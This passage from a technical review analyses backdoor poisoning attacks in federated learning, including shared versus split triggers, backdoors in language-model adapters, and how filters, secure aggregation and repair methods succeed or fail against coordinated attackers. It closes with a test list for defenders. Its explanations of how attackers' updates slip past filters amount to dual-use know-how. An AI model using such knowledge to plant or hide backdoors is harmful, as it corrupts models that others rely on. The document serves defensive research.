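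Krum and FreqFed, two of the three tested defences, are meant to filter out poisoned updates. They kept the ASR near zero when fewer than half of the clients were affected, but failed once affected clients were the majority. The abstract's claim that existing defences are "fundamentally ineffective" is therefore too broad.

### Do the clients push in the same direction?

Zhao and colleagues explain their results as the build-up of a common signal. In each round, they subtract the average update of the clean clients from that of the affected clients. The direction of this difference, v, is their estimate of the backdoor's direction. They then divide the server's combined update Δ into a part along v, written Δᵥ, and a remainder, and calculate the backdoor signal-to-noise ratio:

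BSNR = ‖Δᵥ‖² / ‖Δ − Δᵥ‖²

A high ratio means that much of the combined update points in the backdoor's direction. In the experiments, the ratio rose early in training and fell once the model had learned the trigger and the poisoned examples produced little loss. Its peak was highest when about half of the clients were affected. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower peaks above that share to the measurement, because the few remaining clean clients give a poor estimate of normal training.

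The signal builds up only if the affected clients push in similar directions. Suppose four of ten clients each add a backdoor push of length 1, and every pair of pushes has cosine similarity c. The squared length of the averaged push is

(4 + 12c) / 100

If all four clients train on the same trigger and push in the same direction, c is 1 and the result is 0.16. If their triggers produce unrelated pushes, c is 0 and the result is 0.04, a quarter as much. Separate triggers with the same target answer would probably give a result between these two, since each client still trains the model to produce that answer.

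The similarity of the attackers' updates could depend on which parts of the model they change. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) plants backdoors through the embeddings of rare words, the lists of numbers that represent those words inside the model. Attackers with different rare words would change different embeddings, and benign clients whose data lacks those words would do little to directly undo the changes. Attackers might then gain less from renewing one another's backdoors.

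Zhao and colleagues instead train adapters that process every word. Their adapters have rank 4, so the change to each adapted weight matrix has at most four independent directions. Several triggers could therefore interact in these adapters much as image triggers with shared features do.

### Shared words and separate words

Zhao and colleagues did not compare shared textual triggers with separate ones. They used four rare strings but reported only one ASR for the whole set. Their comparison of "Firstly" with the rare strings varies the kind of trigger, not whether clients share it.

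A matched test could use the same four strings. In one group, four affected clients would add all four strings to each poisoned question. In the other, each client would add only its own string. Both groups would use the same clients, target answer and number of poisoned questions, and the researchers would test each string alone and all four together.

The second group would represent both a split trigger and independent triggers with a common target, because the training data would be identical. Testing all four strings together would measure the split attack, while testing each string alone would measure what independent attackers achieved. In a third group, all four clients would use the same string, with a separate run for each of the four strings. This would show how much the clients gained by agreeing on a string.

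## What the defences see and what they should test

Sharing a trigger can make attackers easier or harder to stop, depending on what the defence examines. A server that compares updates may notice several clients training on the same pattern. Someone who has only the finished model can't tell who contributed what and must look for the triggers instead. Lian and colleagues point out that what a defence observes can differ from what it protects. For example, a filter on updates is meant to protect the model but doesn't test whether the model responds to a trigger.

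### Four ways to filter updates

In FoolsGold, the server adds up the updates each client has sent so far and measures the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. If two totals point in almost the same direction, the server gives both clients less weight in the average. The method requires that honest clients' totals be less alike than attackers' totals, and that the server be able to recognise a client from one round to the next.

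Multi-Krum discards updates that lie far from the rest. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Krum score of an update as the sum of the distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of updates and m is the number of attackers the server is configured to handle. Krum keeps only the update with the lowest score, while Multi-Krum keeps several. Lian and colleagues used ten updates per round and set m to 2, so each score summed the distances to six neighbours and the server kept eight updates.

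FLAME first groups updates by cosine similarity and rejects those outside the main group. It then shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median, and finally adds random noise to weaken whatever is left of a backdoor.

In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small, clean dataset and weights each client's update by its cosine similarity to the server's update. The server gives no weight to updates that point away from its own and rescales the others to the same length as its own.

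### Attackers who resemble one another

A small example shows how these rules respond to shared and independent triggers. Suppose only five of a model's weights matter. The first two change with what clients 1 and 2 learn from their own data, the next two belong to triggers 1 and 2, and the last raises the target label's score on any input.

| Update | Data 1 | Data 2 | Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 | Label |
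|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Attacker 2, same trigger | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Attacker 2, own trigger | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lengths. Every update here has length √14, so the two cases are

shared trigger: (3 × 3 + 1 × 1) / 14 = 0.71

independent triggers: (1 × 1) / 14 = 0.07

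If the attackers used different target labels, they would not have even the last entry in common, and the similarity would be zero. FoolsGold would reduce the weight of attackers who share a trigger and barely change the weight of those with independent triggers. In this example, a split trigger with separate pieces would look the same as independent triggers.

Under Multi-Krum, resemblance can help attackers. The two updates with a shared trigger are √8 ≈ 2.8 apart, and those with independent triggers are √26 ≈ 5.1 apart. Attackers that are close together lower one another's scores, and if four of them took part in the same round, each would have three accomplices among its six possible neighbours. The resemblance that reduces their weight under FoolsGold would then make them look more normal.

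FLTrust ignores how similar the attackers are to each other. If the server's own update is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), an honest client with the update (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) has a similarity of 0.71 to it. Each attacker has a similarity of 0.38, whichever trigger it uses.

Similarity alone is poor evidence of an attack, because honest clients can also send similar updates. Two honest clients with overlapping data might send (2, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0, 0, 0), which have a similarity of 0.8. A server that flagged every pair above 0.7 would flag these two along with the attackers who share a trigger, and would miss every attacker with an independent trigger.

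Unusual updates are also a poor sign of an attacker when clients hold very different data. *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested one attacker among 100 clients on CIFAR-10 with very uneven data. The attacker's updates were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients and had an unremarkable direction. Honest clients with large, variable updates were the most likely to be mistaken for attackers.

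Attackers can also coordinate their updates specifically to get past filters, and Lian and colleagues recommend that defenders test against such attacks.

### What secure aggregation hides

An individual update can reveal something about the data used to compute it, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic procedure that shows the server only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, two clients agree on a random number. One client adds it to its update, and the other subtracts it. If their updates are 5 and 7 and the number is 100, the server receives 105 and −93, which still add up to 12.

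In the five-weight example, the server would see the attackers' combined updates, (2, 2, 6, 0, 2) with a shared trigger or (2, 2, 3, 3, 2) with independent ones, mixed with the updates of every honest client. It could not compute a similarity or a distance between clients, so none of the four filters would work in its usual form. Attackers with a shared trigger would no longer risk being detected because their updates are similar, and their contributions to the backdoor would still add up.

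The server can still examine the combined model. Lian and colleagues note that such defences tend to reduce clean accuracy or need trusted resources, such as clean data. Fenaux and colleagues write that clients can prove cryptographically that their updates stay within a length limit, which makes clipping compatible with secure aggregation. But clipping was one of the weaker defences in the experiments.

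### The defended runs of 2026

Lian and colleagues tested four defences against the same four attackers as before, who used a complete trigger, separate pieces or overlapping pieces. The original tests of DBA compared a split trigger with a lone attacker. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at the end of the attack. Clean accuracy is for the runs with a shared trigger.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR, shared | ASR, split | ASR, overlapping | Malicious updates admitted, shared | Malicious updates admitted, split |
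|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 84.5 | 9.4 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| FLAME | 81.5 | 27.7 | 8.8 | 17.8 | 21.8 | 16.6 |
| FLTrust | 86.5 | 20.6 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 63.5 | 58.2 |
| Clipping with noise | 86.6 | 71.5 | 60.7 | 70.6 | 100 | 100 |

Without a defence, the shared and split triggers had almost the same ASR, about 87%. With each defence, the split trigger did worse than the shared one, and the three filters accepted a smaller share of its updates. Splitting therefore did not help the attackers evade these filters. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the three filters kept the ASR of every arrangement below 3%.

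The gap in ASR does not show that a split trigger is easier to recognise. The four attackers sent about 80 updates, so Multi-Krum admitted roughly four with the shared trigger and three with the split one. Each update with the shared trigger contained the whole pattern, but three updates with the split trigger cannot contain all four pieces, so in a typical run at least one piece never reached the model.

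These runs also provide little evidence about whether defences can detect attackers by their similarity to each other. With four attackers among 100 clients and ten clients drawn per round, two or more attackers are drawn together in only about one round in 20. Three or more are drawn together in about one round in 360, so Multi-Krum, which discards two updates, could almost always have discarded every attacker's update. A test that forces the attackers to participate would be more informative.

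A defence that rejects a fixed number of updates per round discards honest ones whenever there are fewer attackers than rejections. Rounds contained 0.4 attackers on average, but Multi-Krum removed two updates from each, so it must have discarded about 17% of the honest updates. The share of malicious updates admitted does not measure this loss.

FLTrust admitted well over half of the malicious updates but still held the shared trigger's ASR to 20.6%, probably because it gave those updates less weight and limited their length. Its results also depended on how the running statistics of the network's normalisation layers were handled. Lian and colleagues at first passed these statistics through the defences along with the weights. After they corrected this, the share of malicious updates that FLTrust admitted rose from about 26% to about 60%, and ASR rose too.

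Clipping with noise does not reject any updates. Lian and colleagues chose a noise level that lowered clean accuracy by less than one point in calibration, and the defence stopped neither attack on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, the same type of defence left an attack success rate of 66.2% for the shared trigger and only 2.2% for the split one. But the split attack often failed on that network even without a defence, so clipping and noise may explain only part of the low rate.

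### Eight separate triggers under clipping and noise

None of these runs includes independent triggers. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* does test two defences against eight attackers with different triggers and target labels. In the first, the server clips each update Δ by multiplying it by

min(1, S / ‖Δ‖)

so that no update is longer than S, which the study sets to 5. The second adds random noise to each update.

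| Dataset | Average ASR, no defence | With clipping | With noise | Clean accuracy, no defence | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.8 | 84.8 | 81.8 | 84.1 | 82.7 |
| MNIST | 84.8 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.8 | 79.1 | 56.2 | 76.2 | 41.7 |

On Fashion-MNIST, clipping changed the results for each of the eight triggers by at most 0.04 points, so the limit very likely took effect rarely, if at all. A lower limit might have had some effect, and the test therefore doesn't show that clipping fails against independent attackers in general.

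On CIFAR-10, the noise reduced the average ASR by about 21 points and clean accuracy by about 35, so it harmed the ordinary task more than the backdoors. With noise, ASR fell to 13.0% for the weakest trigger but was still 78.1% for the strongest.

Eight of the ten clients in every round were attackers, so filters that look for a minority of unusual updates could not have worked, however the attackers chose their triggers. A fairer test of the filters would keep the eight triggers but have the server choose the clients at random.

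### Reconstructing a trigger from the finished model

A defender who distrusts a finished model can search it for a trigger. Neural Cleanse does this separately for each label t. It looks for a pattern p and a mask m, which specifies how much of the pattern to apply to each pixel, and tries to keep the mask small:

minimise over m and p: ℓ(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ × size of m

Here f is the model, x is a clean image, and the loss ℓ is low when the model confidently predicts t. The constant λ sets how strongly the search favours a small mask. Making a clean model classify images of every other class as t should take a large change to the images, whereas in a backdoored model a small patch may be enough. The defender can then repair the model by training it on trusted images with the reconstructed pattern added and their correct labels kept.

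Pruning is based on the idea that some neurons respond to the trigger but are almost inactive on ordinary images. The defender measures each neuron's activity on trusted images and removes the least active ones. Fine-pruning adds some further training on the same images.

Lian and colleagues tried both methods, and fine-tuning alone, on retrained CIFAR-10 models, using 100 trusted images. The table gives the full trigger's average ASR before and after repair, and the best single piece's average ASR after Neural Cleanse.

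| Network and layout | Trigger in training | Before repair | After fine-pruning | After Neural Cleanse | Best piece after Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, compact | Complete | 87.0 | 85.6 | 20.9 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18, compact | Split | 86.4 | 85.9 | 11.7 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-18, corners | Complete | 85.7 | 85.9 | 35.4 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-18, corners | Split | 92.7 | 92.3 | 58.4 | 11.2 |
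| VGG-11, compact | Complete | 81.1 | 83.3 | 27.7 | 5.0 |
| VGG-11, compact | Split | 75.4 | 80.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |

Fine-pruning and fine-tuning left the backdoors in place. After fine-pruning, a single piece still reached 70.5% in the split models with ResNet-18 and the compact layout.

Models trained on pieces of a trigger respond to single pieces, so a repair aimed at the whole pattern might have left one piece working. Lian and colleagues looked for cases where the full trigger fell below 20% while a piece stayed at 50% or more, and found none. On VGG-11, however, the best piece slightly outperformed the full trigger after the repair, so testing only the full trigger would have understated the remaining risk.

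The position of the pieces mattered more. In the compact layout, the split backdoor ended up weaker than the complete one. With the pieces in the corners, the split backdoor kept 58.4%, while the complete trigger in the same positions kept 35.4%. The split backdoor led in all five seeds, by 13.0 to 47.7 points, although its average lead before the repair was only 7.1 points.

Lian and colleagues do not establish why separated pieces survive the repair better. The search found a working pattern for every model, with 99% success. But it may have found only one of several patterns that work, and training the model to ignore that one could leave the others partly intact. The linear example suggests that four weakened pieces can still form an effective trigger together, and here the full trigger did far better than the best piece.

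Neural Cleanse reduced clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. Fine-tuning alone reduced it by about five points without removing any backdoors, so training on only 100 images probably caused much of the loss. More trusted data might reduce the loss, but each method was tested in only one configuration.

### When one search is not enough

Nobody has repeated these repairs with independent triggers in a matched federated experiment, but the way the search works suggests two problems.

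If several attackers choose the same target label, the search returns only one pattern for that label, which tends to be the smallest or the easiest to find. The repair trains the model to ignore that pattern, but another attacker's trigger may keep working unless it activates the same features inside the network. The defender could repeat the search and repair until no small pattern remains, though each repair is likely to reduce clean accuracy.

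If the attackers choose different labels, a separate search for each label could find all their triggers, but the defender must still decide which patterns are suspiciously small. Defenders commonly compare each pattern's size with the median. Suppose a model has ten labels, one of them backdoored. The pattern for the backdoored label has 20 pixels, and the patterns for the other nine range from 92 to 110. If the median is 100 and the typical deviation is 6, the small pattern is 80 pixels below the median, about 13 times the typical deviation, so it clearly stands out.

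Now suppose that five labels have backdoors with patterns of 20 to 28 pixels, and the other five need 98 to 108. The median is 63, halfway between the groups, and every pattern lies about 40 pixels from it, so none stands out. With eight backdoored labels, as in the non-cooperative experiments, most patterns would be small. A similar problem may explain why Neural Cleanse struggled in the pooled experiments when ten triggers led to different labels.

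A defender could use a fixed size limit instead of a comparison between labels, but a suitable limit depends on the dataset and the network. The certificate for graph models requires no search because it covers any trigger below a stated size.

### Testing how a model behaves

BackdoorIndicator, a defence from 2024, tests each client's model instead of comparing it with the others. Before sending out the shared model, the server trains it to give random labels to images unrelated to the task. Honest training tends to erase these associations, but training a backdoor helps preserve those with the backdoor's target label. The server therefore checks each label separately and flags the client if the returned model still assigns that label to too many of the images trained with it.

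Li and colleagues found that this method wrongly flags honest clients, because a network may give many unfamiliar images the same label even if the server has planted nothing. Their own method, Coward, reverses the test. The server plants a harmless backdoor as a watermark and treats a client as malicious if the client's training erases it. This relies on the fact that a new backdoor often suppresses a different one planted earlier. Honest clients' models are now expected to give the planted answer, so a tendency to give unfamiliar images the same label counts against them less. Li and colleagues report that Coward wrongly flags far fewer honest clients.

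Both methods judge each client separately, so they could in principle catch independent attackers whose updates have nothing in common. But both require inspecting individual models, which secure aggregation prevents.

The main uncertainty is whether one backdoor reliably preserves or erases another. In the pooled experiments with triggers added one after another, training on a new trigger wiped out some earlier backdoors and revived another. The effect may depend on the target labels and on how similar the triggers are. For instance, an attacker whose target happens to match the watermark's class might leave the watermark intact. With several attackers, the shared model may already contain their backdoors when the server plants its own.

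The BackdoorIndicator paper tested DBA with 40% of clients malicious and present in every round, according to Lian and colleagues, but it measured only the full trigger. A useful experiment for either method would give each attacker its own trigger and rotate the target labels, including the label the server uses for its watermark.

### Filters combined with fine-tuning

Fenaux and colleagues argue that filters and repairs have complementary weaknesses. They describe an attack by δ, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. Filters work best when δ is large, because the malicious updates stand out. Fine-tuning on clean data works best when δ is small, because it needs to change the model only a little to remove the backdoor. If a filter stops every attack with δ above δ₁ and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with δ below δ₂, attackers can succeed only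 when δ is between δ₂ and δ₁, and this gap disappears if δ₂ is at least as large as δ₁.

The test used 20 clients on CIFAR-10, up to eight of them malicious. The attackers worked together, knew the defence and its settings, and could see every honest update before sending their own. The server fine-tuned the model for 100 passes over 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training data. The table gives the results for attacks adapted to each defence. The first three rows are for eight attackers, and the last two show the smallest number of attackers that defeated the combination.

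| Filter | Attackers | ASR with the filter and fine-tuning | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Krum | 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics, which combines several distances | 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |
| Clipping | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |
| Median of means, which averages groups and takes their median | 2 | 84.7 | 79.1 |

Against eight attackers, the ASR was above 98% when any of the first three filters or fine-tuning was used alone. Combining a filter with fine-tuning is therefore far more effective than using either alone. The three best combinations also remained effective with uneven client data and on MNIST, where ASRs ranged from 11.7% to 37.9%.

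Fenaux and colleagues call these three defences undefeated because their ASR stayed below 50%. A backdoor that works on more than a third of images could still be serious in practice. With these defences, clean accuracy was also five to ten points below the 84.6% an undefended model reached against eight attackers. The combination with clipping is the best suited to secure aggregation, but it failed against four attackers.

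Fine-tuning was much more effective here than in Lian and colleagues' repair tests, perhaps because the server had 20 times as many trusted images and trained for 20 times as many passes. The server also limited the size of each training step, which kept the repair from damaging the model.

In a separate test with attacks that did not adapt to the defence, eight DBA attackers reached 3.6% to 3.8% against the three best combinations. The BadNet attack, in which all eight attackers presumably used the same complete trigger, reached 3.1% to 4.0%. These results are too close to zero to show whether a shared or a split trigger works better against the defence.

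The theory also fits independent attackers less well. Because δ averages the malicious updates, it is smaller when the attackers use different triggers. If each of four attackers changes its own trigger weight by 3, the average change is 0.75 on each of the four weights, which gives a distance of 1.5. If all four share one trigger, the distance is 3. The individual updates deviate equally in both cases, so a defender who faces independent attackers would need to consider a separate δ for each one.

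### What fifteen papers measured

Most papers on defences don't test enough arrangements to settle these questions. Lian and colleagues examined fifteen peer-reviewed papers from 2021 to 2025 that include DBA in their experiments, eleven proposing defences and four proposing attacks. They selected the papers deliberately from major conferences, so the counts are not estimates of how common each practice is across the field.

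| What the papers reported or tested | Number out of 15 |
|---|---|
| How many clients ran DBA | 11 |
| Whether these clients joined by force or by random selection | 7 |
| Whether DBA's updates were scaled | 1 |
| A complete trigger with the same attackers, by design | 1 |
| The same comparison, but only implicit in the set-up | 3 |
| Single pieces of the trigger | 0 |

The number of attackers varied widely even among the papers that reported it. One let a single attacker act per round, while another had six attackers among ten clients. Two papers that report good results against DBA may therefore have tested quite different threats.

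Four papers used a complete trigger with an equal number of attackers, but none presented this as a comparison with DBA. No paper tested single pieces of the trigger, so the results don't show whether any piece still worked on its own after the defence.

### A test list for defenders

A defence should face each of the arrangements below, with the same clients, data and participation schedule wherever possible.

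| Attack | Triggers and labels to test afterwards | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A lone attacker with a complete trigger | The complete trigger | Whether the defence fails only when attackers are numerous |
| Several attackers with a shared trigger | The complete trigger and its pieces | Whether resemblance exposes the attackers or helps them pass |
| Several attackers with a split trigger, compact and spread out | The full trigger, every piece and every combination | Whether a piece or a group of pieces survives |
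| Independent triggers with one target label | Each attacker's trigger separately | Whether a repair removed only the trigger it found |
| Independent triggers with different target labels | Each trigger against every label | Whether the defence missed a label, or a trigger now leads to a rival's label |

Testing a defence without a shared trigger would be as risky as testing it without independent ones. For instance, training one model per contributor, each without that contributor's data, can protect against independent attackers but fails when two attackers share a trigger and a label.

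The extra measurements need little computing. The pieces of a four-piece trigger can be combined in 15 ways, so the testers run the model on 15 versions of the test images, without further training. For four independent triggers on a ten-class task, they run it on four versions and count how often each of the ten labels appears. They should run the same tests on a clean model as a baseline.

Testers should report each result alongside the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy without the defence. For filters, they should also report the shares of malicious and honest updates that the filter accepts. When there are several triggers, they should give the highest ASR that any one trigger achieves against the defence, as well as the average.
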